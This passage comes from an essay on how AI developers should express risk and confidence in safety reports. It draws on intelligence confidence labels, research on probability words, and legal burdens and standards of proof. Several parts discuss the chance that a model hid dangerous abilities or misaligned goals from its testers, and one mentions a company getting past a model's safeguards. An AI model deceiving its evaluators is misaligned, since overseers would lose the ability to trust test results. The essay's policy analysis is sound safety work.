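AI risk reports can layer judgments in the same way. Anthropic supported its claim that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex work partly by pointing to the model's similarity to its predecessors. That argument is fair if the report also includes the doubts about those predecessors. If each report cites the previous conclusion without its caveats, the conclusion will look firmer with every model even though the evidence has not changed.

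### What "low confidence" means

After Iraq, US agencies used confidence levels much more often, but with little agreement on what they meant. A paper by the National Intelligence University (2024), written in 2019, reports that agencies used different criteria and that analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default. Senior readers complained that they could not tell confidence from likelihood. The rule against combining the two in one sentence was meant to reduce this confusion, but it continued. Anthropic's labels also tend towards the middle, with 11 of the 18 in its 2025 table marked "moderate".

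The university's paper treats it as nonsensical to say, for example, that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow and that we have low confidence in this judgment. Yet in 2007 Michael Hayden, then head of the CIA, gave President Bush a very similar judgment. Analysts were virtually certain that a reactor in the Syrian desert was part of a weapons programme, but they could not find the rest of the programme, so Hayden gave the judgment "with low confidence". Bush decided not to bomb the reactor, because his policy required an imminent threat.

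Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, tell this story to show that "confidence" covers several things that can vary separately. They divide it into three:

| Component | What low confidence means | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of available evidence | The judgment depends more on prior beliefs than on evidence about this case | Whether a leader can justify acting on it |
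| Range of reasonable opinion | Informed people could give very different probabilities | The legitimacy of acting, and whether to look into the disagreement |
| Responsiveness to new information | Further study, in the time available, could change the judgment a great deal | Whether to act now or wait |

Hayden's low confidence was about the evidence for this particular case. A doctor could similarly tell a patient who has had no tests that she almost certainly doesn't have a rare disease, simply because it is rare. But if "confidence" means how good the grounds are for the probability itself, the university is right, because someone with poor grounds for a probability shouldn't give one close to 100%. A reader therefore can't interpret "almost certain, low confidence" without knowing which meaning the author intended.

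The search for Osama bin Laden shows why the value of waiting for more information should be assessed as a separate component. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad at 95%, and the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. President Obama first asked for more intelligence. By the spring of 2011, the evidence was still circumstantial and the experts still disagreed, but analysts had run out of practical ways to get proof, and each week of delay gave the people inside more time to leave. Obama ordered the raid.

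In January 2025, the CIA said that it assessed "with low confidence" that COVID-19 was more likely to have come from research than from nature. It meant that a research origin was more likely, but that the evidence was weak and the judgment might easily change. A reader who takes "low confidence" as a likelihood will think the agency considered a research origin improbable, while one who ignores the label will think the agency had settled the question. The CIA had also put the likelihood and the confidence level in one sentence, which ODNI tells analysts not to do.

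### Experiments on words, numbers and confidence

Kent's board was not unusual in disagreeing about what such words mean. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, an early survey of intelligence staff, found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement on other expressions. Dhami and Mandel's review of later research, *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (2022), reports that for some physicians "possible" covered a span of 63 percentage points. Patients take the same words to mean a greater risk than clinicians do. Readers generally overestimate the low probabilities that words are meant to convey and underestimate the high ones.

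Publishing a table of definitions does not solve this. The UN's climate panel has one, but in one study only 28% of readers' interpretations agreed with it. Putting the numbers in brackets after each phrase raised agreement to 54%. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) instead set the ranges according to how people already used the words, and this worked better than the panel's version. Dhami and Mandel note that such tables still fall far short of full agreement.

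Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested whether it is best to give probabilities in both words and numbers. Their 1,202 participants in Canada and the United States saw NATO's table of probability words and then read a forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. The forecast described this as "likely", as having a "60% – 90%" chance, or as both. Participants then estimated the probability that the analyst had in mind.

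People's answers matched NATO's definitions better when they read numbers than when they read words, on all three measures the researchers used. Adding the word to the number didn't improve agreement further. It is unsurprising that people who have just read "60% – 90%" answer in that range. The worse result for words alone is more telling, because about half of the people in that group had seen the word's numerical range in NATO's table shortly before. The definitions also differ between allies. NATO calls an 85% chance "likely", ODNI calls it "very likely" and the UK calls it "highly likely".

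Numbers also reduced what psychologists call the fifty-fifty blip, a cluster of answers at exactly 50% from people who often mean that they have no idea. Here it is the readers who confuse an unstudied risk with a coin toss.

Words for probability may also imply advice that the writer did not intend. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities convey an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers convey the probability more clearly. A board that reads "the risk is very low" may take it as a recommendation to go ahead.

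Friedman and Zeckhauser tested how decision-makers respond to confidence. In August 2016, they gave 223 officials at the US National War College three hypothetical decisions, including whether to send soldiers to rescue hostages who might not be in the building. Each official read one of two probabilities, 15 percentage points apart. The officials also read whether analysts had a little or a lot of reliable evidence, whether the analysts disagreed slightly or significantly, and whether more investigation could change their assessment. The researchers varied all four details at random.

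Each of the four influenced at least two of the officials' answers about whether to act, whether to wait, and whether the decision was ethically or politically defensible. The possibility of learning more had its largest effect on willingness to wait. When officials read that further work could change the assessment, they favoured delay about equally whether or not the analysts disagreed, at 5.3 and 5.2 on a seven-point scale. When further work would not help, support for delay was 5.0 if the analysts disagreed and 4.3 if they mostly agreed. This makes sense because disagreement among experts is a reason for caution even when more study won't resolve it.

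In a second experiment, 1,000 members of the public made political forecasts and rated their own confidence on the three components. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time. When forecasting whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election, they tended to say they had good evidence and were unlikely to change their minds, but that reasonable people could disagree.

These were short surveys about invented or low-stakes questions, so they don't show how a president or a company board would behave. They also didn't test the labels that agencies use, such as "moderate confidence". The officials responded to plain sentences about evidence, disagreement and further study, so the results support writing such sentences more than using the labels.

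### "Very low" and "moderately confident" in AI risk reports

Anthropic concluded in 2025 that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was "very low, but not completely negligible". The official tables are too coarse to show what probability this means. ODNI's stops at 1%, and the UK's "remote chance" covers everything from one in 20 downwards. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case set the unacceptable level of risk at one in ten million a year, so a tolerable risk and one far above that level would both count as "remote". AI developers need finer distinctions at that end of the scale than intelligence analysts usually do.

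Using Directive 203's likelihood terms without its table of probabilities could be worse. In early 2026, Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was "very unlikely" to be able to hide misaligned goals from its tests. To a US official trained on the directive, that phrase means a chance of between 5% and 20%. Anthropic may have meant a much lower chance, but it didn't give a figure.

"Moderately confident" has the same double meaning as "high confidence" did in 2002. Anthropic used the phrase in its report on Claude Mythos Preview, for the claim that the model had not hidden dangerous tendencies during testing. It could mean that the claim is about 70% likely, or that the claim is very likely but the evidence for it is only fairly good. The first reading leaves about a 30% chance that the model deceived its testers, which would matter to a board.

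For very small risks, likelihood and confidence can't be fully separated. Suppose a developer's analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in 10,000, but there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is one in 100. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.11%, which is eleven times the developer's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. On this reasoning, Anthropic was right to raise its rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026 because of "increased uncertainty", but it should have given both its estimate if the analysis is sound and the chance that the analysis isn't.

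### Would numbers claim too much?

The UK government tells analysts to avoid figures such as 55% because most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data, and readers might think the figures overly precise. Goemans and colleagues gave a similar reason for using words in their cyber template. Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", also thought that fixed odds gave language a bogus precision. The US Defense Intelligence Agency put percentages into two of its main product lines in January 1976, as a CIA history describes, and later dropped the trial.

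Giving a range answers part of this objection. A developer who thinks the chance is between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 can write exactly that, and the width of the range shows how little the developer knows. "Very low" hides that uncertainty and leaves readers to guess what the phrase means. Dhami and Mandel (2021), in *Words or numbers?*, accept that numbers are harder to get from analysts and that some readers misunderstand them. They argue that training can reduce these problems, whereas the vagueness of words is built in. According to *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), the worry that precise figures would bias analysts or decision-makers had rarely been tested rigorously.

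Numerical estimates also make it possible to check whether experts are wrong. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman examined national security officials' judgments of uncertainty. The Japan Times' *Decision maker be careful of loudest voices* (2025) reports that he analyzed more than 60,000 judgments by officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners, and found that the officials tended to be overconfident. AI developers may well be overconfident too, and could find out by publishing numerical forecasts that they can check later, such as how often a model will misbehave after release.

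Anthropic gave no figure because its staff could not agree on a precise one, but such disagreement is useful. When one official told Obama 95% and the deputy director told him 60%, Obama asked why they differed. He learned that the deputy director's experience with Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Anthropic could publish the spread of its staff's estimates, with the main reasons for the high and low ones.

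The objection is harder to answer when even a wide range would have to be invented. Kent's office once had to produce tables showing how another country might divide a future nuclear stockpile among weapons that did not exist yet. The staff feared that someone would separate the tables from the warnings, so they printed a caution in red across the figures. People would drop the caveats from a company's estimate of catastrophic risk at least as quickly. If a developer has no basis for a range, it should write that the likelihood is unknown, which Kent wanted analysts to convey by writing "possible" without a qualifier. It should not write "very low" instead, because that is a claim about likelihood and needs the same support as a number.

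### A label that someone can use

A usable label needs an exact claim, with a period of time, and a range for its likelihood. It should then replace the word "confidence" with the facts that the word is supposed to summarise: what the judgment rests on, how far informed people disagree, and what could change it. With invented figures, "we are moderately confident that the model did not hide anything" might become:

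> The chance that the model hid a dangerous ability during our tests is between 2% and 15%. We base this estimate on the model's poor results when we asked it to deceive us, and we assume that it was trying. Six of our eight reviewers put the chance below 5%, and two put it above 10%. In three weeks, we could train a copy of the model to hide an ability and see whether the tests find it. If the tests missed the ability more than a quarter of the time, we would raise our estimate above 15%.

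This is longer than a label, but a board could act on it. Its members can see which assumption to question and decide whether a three-week delay is worth it. A reviewer can later ask whether anyone ran the test.

The developer should state what would lead it to lower a judgment before the evidence arrives. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and visited a vaccine institute that the October estimate had identified as a likely site for making biological weapons. They found no sign of such work. Analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience and Iraqi deception, and kept their judgment. If they had stated in October what an inspection would have to find, or fail to find, for them to lower it, they would have found the result much harder to explain away.

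## Burdens and standards of proof in law

A board may know how likely a safety claim is to be true, and what that estimate is based on, and still not know whether to release the model. Judges and juries have the same difficulty, because they must reach a verdict even when the evidence leaves them unsure. They rely on the *burden of proof*, which determines which party must establish a claim and loses if it does not, and the *standard of proof*, which sets how strongly that party must establish it.

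### Who brings the evidence and who loses a tie

Lawyers in the English-speaking world use "burden of proof" for two different duties. A party with the *burden of production* must put forward enough evidence for the court to consider the issue at all. A party with the *burden of persuasion* loses if the judge or jury is still unconvinced after hearing all the evidence.

The burden of persuasion matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. The US Department of Labor used to apply a "true doubt" rule to benefits claims, including those of coal miners with black lung disease, under which the claimant won if the evidence was evenly balanced. In a 1994 opinion by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, the Supreme Court rejected the rule because it shifted the burden of persuasion to the party opposing the claim, while a federal statute put that burden on the claimant. After the ruling, claimants lost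 in evenly balanced cases, even though the same medical evidence would previously have won them benefits.

Courts usually give both burdens to the party that wants something changed. The State Bar of Michigan's *Michigan Rule of Evidence 301, I Presume* explains that a plaintiff disturbs the natural order of things by suing, and that whoever alleges a fact should suffer the consequences of failing to prove it. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* gives a more practical explanation, which is that a court can't look for evidence itself and so needs a rule for dividing the work of presenting it. On that view, it makes sense to give the work to whoever can do it most easily, which for most facts about an AI model is the developer.

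A *presumption* is a rule that a court will accept one fact once a party has proved another, unless the other side responds. For example, courts commonly presume that a properly posted letter arrived. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption in a US civil case shifts the burden of production to the other side but leaves the burden of persuasion where it was. Under the Idaho Rules of Evidence, if the other side produces no evidence, the court must treat the presumed fact as proved. To avoid this, the other side needs only enough evidence for reasonable people to conclude that the fact is untrue.

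A regulator could also use presumptions for AI. It might presume that a new model has every dangerous ability its predecessor had, so a developer who ran no tests would have to plan for those abilities. The regulator and the developer would then know how to treat the claim even while its truth was unknown.

Buhl and colleagues start by presuming that a system is unsafe, which gives the developer the burden of persuasion but doesn't specify how convincing its argument must be. Schauer and Zeckhauser (1996) point out in *On the Degree of Confidence for Adverse Decisions* that the presumption of innocence is similarly compatible with any standard of proof. Presuming that a system is unsafe also doesn't mean estimating that it probably is, just as a court that presumes innocence isn't estimating how many defendants are guilty.

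### Three standards and the numbers people attach to them

US courts mainly use three standards at trial. *Preponderance of the evidence* means more likely than not. *Clear and convincing evidence* is stricter, and *proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, the criminal standard, is the strictest. In 1995, a criminal jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder, but he later lost a civil case over the same killings under the preponderance standard.

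In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the Supreme Court explained when each civil standard of proof applies. A food distributor had refused to pay its sales representatives overtime, and the law required it to prove that they were exempt. A lower court had demanded clear and convincing evidence. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a preponderance was enough, because this default standard divides the risk of error roughly equally between the two sides. Courts require stronger proof when a statute or the Constitution demands it, or in rare cases when the government seeks to take unusually coercive action, such as revoking a person's citizenship. The employees argued that their employer controlled much of the evidence. The Court replied that this was also true in discrimination cases, where a preponderance is enough. Control of the evidence may therefore be a good reason to give a party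 the burden of proof, but the Court did not accept it as a reason to raise the standard.

Several researchers have asked people to turn the standards into percentages. McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, surveyed federal judges. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey of 124 mostly state judges and compares it with earlier work by Rita Simon and Linda Mahan, who also questioned jurors and students. The averages were:

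| Group | Preponderance | Clear and convincing | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges (Simon and Mahan) | 61% | Not asked | 89% |
| Jurors (Simon and Mahan) | 73% | Not asked | 79% |
| Students (Simon and Mahan) | 73% | Not asked | 89% |
| Federal judges, 1981 | 55% | 75% | 90% |
| Mostly state judges, 2007–2012 | 54% | 73% | 90% |

The judges' averages for reasonable doubt hardly changed in forty years. The jurors' answers are more worrying, because they put the civil and criminal standards only six points apart. The sample was only 69 jurors from one county in Illinois, but a later study of 480 adults in mock juries found an average of 61% for the criminal standard.

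The averages also hide disagreement among judges. In McCauliff's survey, 21 of 171 judges said that proof beyond a reasonable doubt meant 100% certainty. Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in New York, rejected that reading because it would mean acquitting all the guilty. He surveyed the ten judges of his district, and those who gave a figure for proof beyond a reasonable doubt put it between 76% and 95%. One judge put a variant of the clear and convincing standard at 90% and reasonable doubt at 85%, reversing the official order. Solan argues in *Refocusing the Burden of Proof in Criminal Cases* that this reversal may be common, and that clear and convincing evidence is in practice the harder standard to meet.

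Judges in Simon's survey almost unanimously opposed using percentages at trial, and several in McCauliff's objected that proof is a matter of quality rather than quantity. But numbers seem to influence verdicts more reliably than words do. According to *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, a review of research on jurors' comprehension, people gave fewer verdicts for plaintiffs as the standard rose if the instructions included a probability. With only legal wording, a stricter standard did not have the intended effect. A company that tells its reviewers to look for "strong" evidence should expect the same problem.

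Using numbers can also cause mistakes. In 2004, an appeals court in Washington, D.C. overturned a finding that a juvenile had committed robbery. The only evidence came from the victim, who had rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The majority compared her rating with Simon and Mahan's survey, in which judges had wanted a higher figure for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A dissenting judge called the effort to quantify the standard "a search for fool's gold". The majority may have been right that the evidence was too weak, but it compared how sure the victim felt with how probable the judges thought guilt should be. Witnesses who feel 75% sure may be right more or less often than 75% of the time.

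Courts use three standards of proof, though in theory they could have a separate one for every level of seriousness. Clermont traces the number to psychology in *Procedure's Magical Number Three*. The criminal standard is especially rigid. Ross notes in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that courts apply it to petty theft and war crimes alike.

### Deriving a standard from the costs of error

The legal scholar John Kaplan proposed in 1968 that a standard of proof should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Under his formula, as described in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a court should convict only if the expected harm of acquitting is greater than that of convicting. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is a 90% probability of guilt. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%, the civil standard.

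The same reasoning applies to releasing an AI system. Let *p* be the probability that the system is safe, *L* the loss from deploying it if it is unsafe, and *B* the benefit lost by withholding it if it is safe. Deploying has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*, and withholding has an expected cost of *pB*. Deploying is better when:

(1 − *p*)*L* < *pB*, which means *p* > *L*/(*L* + *B*)

If *L* is 99 times *B*, the system should be at least 99% likely to be safe. At 95%, the expected loss from deploying would be 0.05 × 99, or 4.95 times *B*, against an expected benefit of 0.95 times *B*.

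The threshold depends on whose losses count. Suppose a developer would receive all of *B* but pay for only a tenth of *L*, with the public bearing the rest. The developer's own threshold would be 9.9/(9.9 + 1), or about 91%. A developer who honestly estimated a 95% chance of safety would then release a system that should have been withheld. This is a reason for someone else to set the standard, or for the law to make the developer pay for more of the loss.

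The threshold is also easy to confuse with an error rate. McCauliff wrote that a 95% criminal standard shows that society prefers to let twenty guilty people go free rather than convict one innocent person. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* explains that the actual ratio depends on how strong the cases before the courts are. Likewise, if the estimates are accurate, a 99% threshold means that at most 1% of released systems should be expected to be unsafe, and fewer if most systems clear the threshold easily.

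Legal scholars disagree about whether courts should calculate standards in this way. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, argues that judges should minimise the expected "justice costs" of their decisions. Others object that a high probability isn't enough for a verdict, for instance when it comes from bare statistics about a group. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, accepts the aim of reducing costs but includes effects outside the courtroom, because a rule that makes cases easier to win also deters people from harmless activities that might look suspicious. A rule for AI would also affect behaviour, because developers who know they will have to show how they trained a model have a reason to keep good records from the start.

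Schauer and Zeckhauser argue that people wrongly apply the criminal standard to decisions outside court. In one of their cases, a Vermont police officer stood trial for sexual harassment. The jury heard only one complainant because the court barred four other witnesses from describing similar treatment. The jury acquitted the officer, and the police department reinstated him as if the verdict had settled whether he should have the job. The department could have considered all five accounts and acted on a lower probability, since it was deciding whether to employ him rather than whether to punish a crime. Similarly, a parent can reasonably turn down a babysitter because of a small chance that an accusation of abuse is true.

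The formula gives the same result for AI, since requiring 99% confidence in safety means stopping a release because of a 1% chance of disaster. A lack of proof that a model is dangerous is a defence suited to a criminal trial, but by itself it is a poor reason to release the model.

### When the possible loss is enormous

If the possible loss is a million times the benefit, the threshold becomes 99.9999%. No current safety case could support that figure. If the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and a system with a flawed argument has a 1% chance of being unsafe, that adds a risk of one in 100,000, which is ten times what the threshold allows. Critics conclude that applying the formula to catastrophic risks amounts to banning AI systems whatever their developers do.

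One reply is that the formula is working properly. If a mistake could do a million times as much harm as success would do good, people should want extraordinary assurance, and a developer who can't provide it has learned that the release is not worth the risk.

The developer may also be able to change the options it is deciding between. According to the MIT notes, a court often can't choose the option that decision theory favors, because it can't find someone partly liable in proportion to the probability of guilt. A developer has more freedom and could release a model only to vetted users, which might divide the possible loss by 10,000 and the benefit by ten. The ratio of loss to benefit would then fall from a million to 1,000, and the threshold to 99.9%, which is still demanding but allows a thousand times as much risk.

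It can be dangerous to withhold a system too. A model that finds weaknesses in software might help hospitals fix them before attackers do. Let *q* be the chance that releasing the model leads to a catastrophe, and *r* the chance that withholding it leads to one of the same size. With *B* as the other expected benefits of release, it is better to release the model when:

*q* < *r* + *B*/*L*

As *L* grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, so the decision becomes a comparison between two risks and the threshold no longer approaches certainty. This reply is sound, but developers could easily abuse it by inventing a large value for *r*. A claim about the danger of *not* releasing a model therefore needs the same evidence and labels as a claim about its safety.

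Some philosophers would avoid probabilities altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Georgi Gardiner that a court should rule out every *relevant* way it could be wrong, probable or not. A reviewer might list the ways a model could have deceived its testers and ask the developer to exclude each one. This is easier than proving a probability of 99.9999%, but somebody has to decide which possibilities are relevant. The size of the loss still matters, because an unlikely catastrophe will usually count as relevant on account of how bad it would be.

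If no available evidence could meet a standard, a regulator that adopts it has imposed a ban. A ban may be justified for some systems, but the regulator should announce it as one rather than invite developers to submit safety cases that can't succeed.

### Who has to prove safety under existing law

US drug law puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. In 1962, it also required them to show that the drugs work. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must refuse a drug if the company has not done adequate tests, or if the tests do not show that the drug is safe for the use described on the label.

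The burden of proof made a great difference in the case of thalidomide. In 1960, a company applied to sell the drug in the United States, where applications took effect automatically unless the FDA objected in time. Neither Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, nor anyone else had proof then that thalidomide caused birth defects, but she kept returning the application because its evidence of safety was inadequate. By late 1961, doctors had connected the drug with severe birth defects in countries that had allowed it. If Kelsey had needed to prove that thalidomide was dangerous, she would have had to approve it.

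Strict approval also does harm, which is harder to see because patients who would have benefited from a drug that never reached the market usually don't know it. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 rules had sharply reduced the number of new drugs and left patients worse off overall.

In the UK, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". If prosecutors show that an employer exposed workers to a risk, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Defendants in criminal cases do not usually have to prove their defence, though the employer need only meet the balance of probabilities, the British name for the preponderance standard. The Court of Appeal upheld the rule in 2002, partly because employers choose to run a regulated business and know what precautions they considered.

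British employers prove that nothing more was practicable by listing the further precautions they could have taken and explaining why the cost of each would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk. Companies often object that nobody can prove a negative, but this method does so, and an AI developer could use it for safeguards. However, it shows only that the developer took the precautions it reasonably could. An AI safety case needs to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a system might still be too dangerous with every practicable safeguard in place.

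The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. But if the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the manufacturer can try to rebut this. Courts can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

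The presumption deals with cases where the company being judged holds most of the evidence, a problem METR's reviewers also faced. A safety case reviewer could use a version of it without any new law. If the developer refuses to share its training records, the reviewer would treat every claim that depends on them as unsupported, and say so publicly. Some developers will have good reasons to refuse, such as security, and could show the records to an independent expert instead.

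### Statements that a product is proven safe

US advertising law ties the wording of a claim to the evidence for it. Since 1972, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for objective claims before making them. What counts as reasonable depends partly on what experts in the field would expect and on how much harm a false claim could do. If an advertisement mentions a particular level of support, as in "tests prove" or "studies show", the advertiser must have at least that level. An advertiser who has only customers' letters can't write "clinically proven", even if the product works.

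This would be a good rule for system cards, whether or not they count as advertising. A developer that writes "Our tests show that the model cannot help with cyberattacks" is claiming a level of support, so it should have tests that experts would accept as showing this. If it has only exercises that the model failed, it should write that the model failed those exercises.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, applies more directly. It prohibits developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The state's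 attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

An advertiser who lacks evidence breaks the FTC's rule even if the claim turns out to be true, whereas a developer violates California's SB 53 only if the statement itself is false or misleading. A developer who writes that the risk is "very low" without much evidence may therefore be safe under SB 53 if nobody can establish what the risk was, or what "very low" meant. A lawyer might advise the company to stay vague for this reason. A more precise claim is easier to attack, but a developer who recorded the evidence for the claim can more easily show that it was reasonable.

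SB 53 also lets developers redact published documents, for instance to protect trade secrets or public safety. Developers who do so must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the complete version for five years. The law therefore requires some of what Anthropic did voluntarily in its reports.

### The argument over frontier AI

SB 53 requires developers to disclose information, not to prove that a model is safe before release. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on implementing the law, describes the "evidence dilemma" behind that choice. Governments that act too soon may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to produce evidence for later decisions by trusting companies to manage risks while government bodies check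 what they say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

The Future of Life Institute has recommended a licensing system for the most advanced general-purpose models, in which the developer has the burden of proving that a system is suitable for release. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of evidence of safety before release as one of the ten gaps it identified, and suggested a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. If Parliament creates such a duty, it will have to decide whether prosecutors must prove that a precaution was missing or developers must prove that no further precaution was practicable.

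The best argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is about incentives. If critics must prove that a model is dangerous, a developer gains by not looking for dangers, because tests it never runs can't be used against it. Requiring the developer to prove safety makes gaps in its testing count against it. The developer also has access to the model, the training data and its own staff, and it decides what to build, while the people who might be harmed have no say.

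Opponents reply that AI models differ from drugs. A drug company tests a product for a particular use, while people use a general-purpose model for more purposes than anyone can list in advance. Proving the model safe for all of them may be impossible. A demanding process could also favour the richest companies and delay useful products, as Peltzman said of drug regulation. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the writer Adam Thierer argued for the opposite default, that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm.

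A further objection is that demanding all the proof before release would prevent developers from collecting evidence that comes only from use, such as the weeks without a major incident that reassured METR about Opus 4.6. A staged release partly answers this objection, since a developer can learn from a few thousand users before it has millions, but rare harms may not appear until the model is widely used.

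Leaving the burden of proof undecided also causes problems. Third Way, a US think tank, argued in 2026 for mandatory vetting before release because companies can leave the existing voluntary arrangement at any time. It also objected to how the US government had used an export control order that June to suspend access to Anthropic's model Fable 5. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. According to Third Way, the government had not systematically evaluated the model or determined that it was riskier than others. No rule established who had to prove what, so neither Anthropic nor the government had a settled standard to meet.

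Much of this disagreement is about the standard of proof. Requiring a developer to show that a system is at least 99% likely to be safe is nearly the same as letting a regulator block it by showing a 1% chance that it is unsafe. The two rules give different results only when there is little or no evidence, because the developer then loses under the first and the regulator under the second. But if the regulator had to prove danger by a preponderance of the evidence, a developer could release a system with an almost 50% chance of causing disaster. Thierer's default is reasonable for a product whose worst failure is small and reversible, but it is hard to defend when the possible loss is many times the benefit, unless "compelling" means something much weaker than it usually does.

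The developer should have to produce the evidence, whoever has the burden of persuasion. This follows from the practical reason for having burdens, and even California's lighter approach depends on companies disclosing what they know.

### A safety case without an opponent

Courts can leave the search for evidence to the parties because each side wants to find what the other has missed. A safety case has no opposing party by default. The developer gathers the evidence, writes the argument and often chooses the reviewer. If nobody else has the time or access to challenge the evidence, almost any well-written safety case will meet the developer's burden of persuasion.

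A reviewer can also end up with the burden of proof by accident. Solan argues that the usual instructions on reasonable doubt focus jurors on whether the defendant can offer an alternative to the prosecution's story. Similarly, a manager might ask a safety reviewer, "Can you give me a specific reason not to release this?" A reviewer who can't think of one may approve the model, although the developer hasn't shown that it is safe. The manager should instead ask whether the evidence meets the standard, and accept "not yet" as an answer.

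A company or regulator could appoint an opponent. The opponent would need access to the model and internal records, enough time to run its own tests, and pay that doesn't depend on the result. The comparison with a trial would still have limits. A court usually decides what happened on a particular occasion, such as whether a driver ran a red light. A safety case is largely about what a system will do in the future, which no witness has seen.

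Trials also end with a decision that is difficult to reopen. The parties present their evidence by a deadline, and the court decides on that record. This finality gives people certainty about matters such as who owns a house. A safety case should stay open, because a new attack or a better testing method may change its conclusion a week after release. The developer therefore needs to know in advance who must prove what when doubts arise.

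US drug law divides the burden of proof in a way that could work for AI safety cases. When the FDA wants to withdraw an approved drug on safety grounds, it first has to produce evidence that raises serious questions about the drug. The manufacturer then has to show that the drug is safe, as it did to get the drug approved. Similarly, a credible report that an AI model has a dangerous ability could require the developer to show again that the model is safe. An outsider could trigger this duty without proving that the model was unsafe, but the developer would not have to respond to every rumour. The reviewer and the developer should agree beforehand on what makes a report credible and whether to restrict the model while they investigate.

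This works only if the developer can still withdraw the model. Once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, other people can keep and run their own copies. The committee listed weak safeguards for irreversible release as a separate gap. If a decision can't be reversed, the possible loss *L* is larger because the harm can continue after people discover it. Under the formula, the developer therefore needs stronger proof to publish the weights than to offer the same model through a service it can switch off.

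## The weight of evidence behind a probability

If a standard of proof is only a probability, a court should find for a party whenever the evidence makes that party's claim probable enough. In some cases that verdict seems plainly wrong because the evidence behind the probability is so thin.

Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, described a rodeo with 1,000 people in the seats, only 499 of whom had paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say whether spectator A paid or climbed over the fence. The chance that A did not pay is 50.1%, just enough for the civil standard. If only that probability matters, the organisers can sue A for the price of admission and win. They can also sue everyone else on the same evidence, and collect 1,000 admission fees while admitting that 499 people had already paid.

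A similar case reached the courts after a bus in Winthrop, Massachusetts, forced a driver to swerve into a parked car in 1941 and did not stop. The driver had not seen the bus clearly, but only one company ran a line on that street, so she sued it. She lost, and lost again on appeal. The appeal judge wrote that the "mathematical chances" perhaps somewhat favoured her claim, but that this was not enough. In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, the philosopher Martin Smith compares this with an imaginary case called Blue Bus, in which the Blue-Bus company owns 90% of the buses in the area.

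It seems unjust to hold the company liable because of its market share. Yet a court would generally hold it liable on the word of one unchallenged eyewitness, and Smith doubts that anyone would put the chance of such a witness being right as high as 90%. The court would accept the testimony but reject the market share evidence, even though the market share gives the higher probability.

### What the statistics lack

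One answer is that the statistics lack *weight*, an idea that goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. The word has two senses, which *Two Conceptions of Weight of Evidence in Peirce's Illustrations* (2016) traces to a single 1878 article. Keynes's sense is the gross amount of relevant evidence. The other, associated with the statistician I. J. Good, is the net balance, or how strongly the evidence favours one side. If five witnesses say the bus was blue and five equally reliable ones say it was red, the gross weight is considerable but the net weight is zero.

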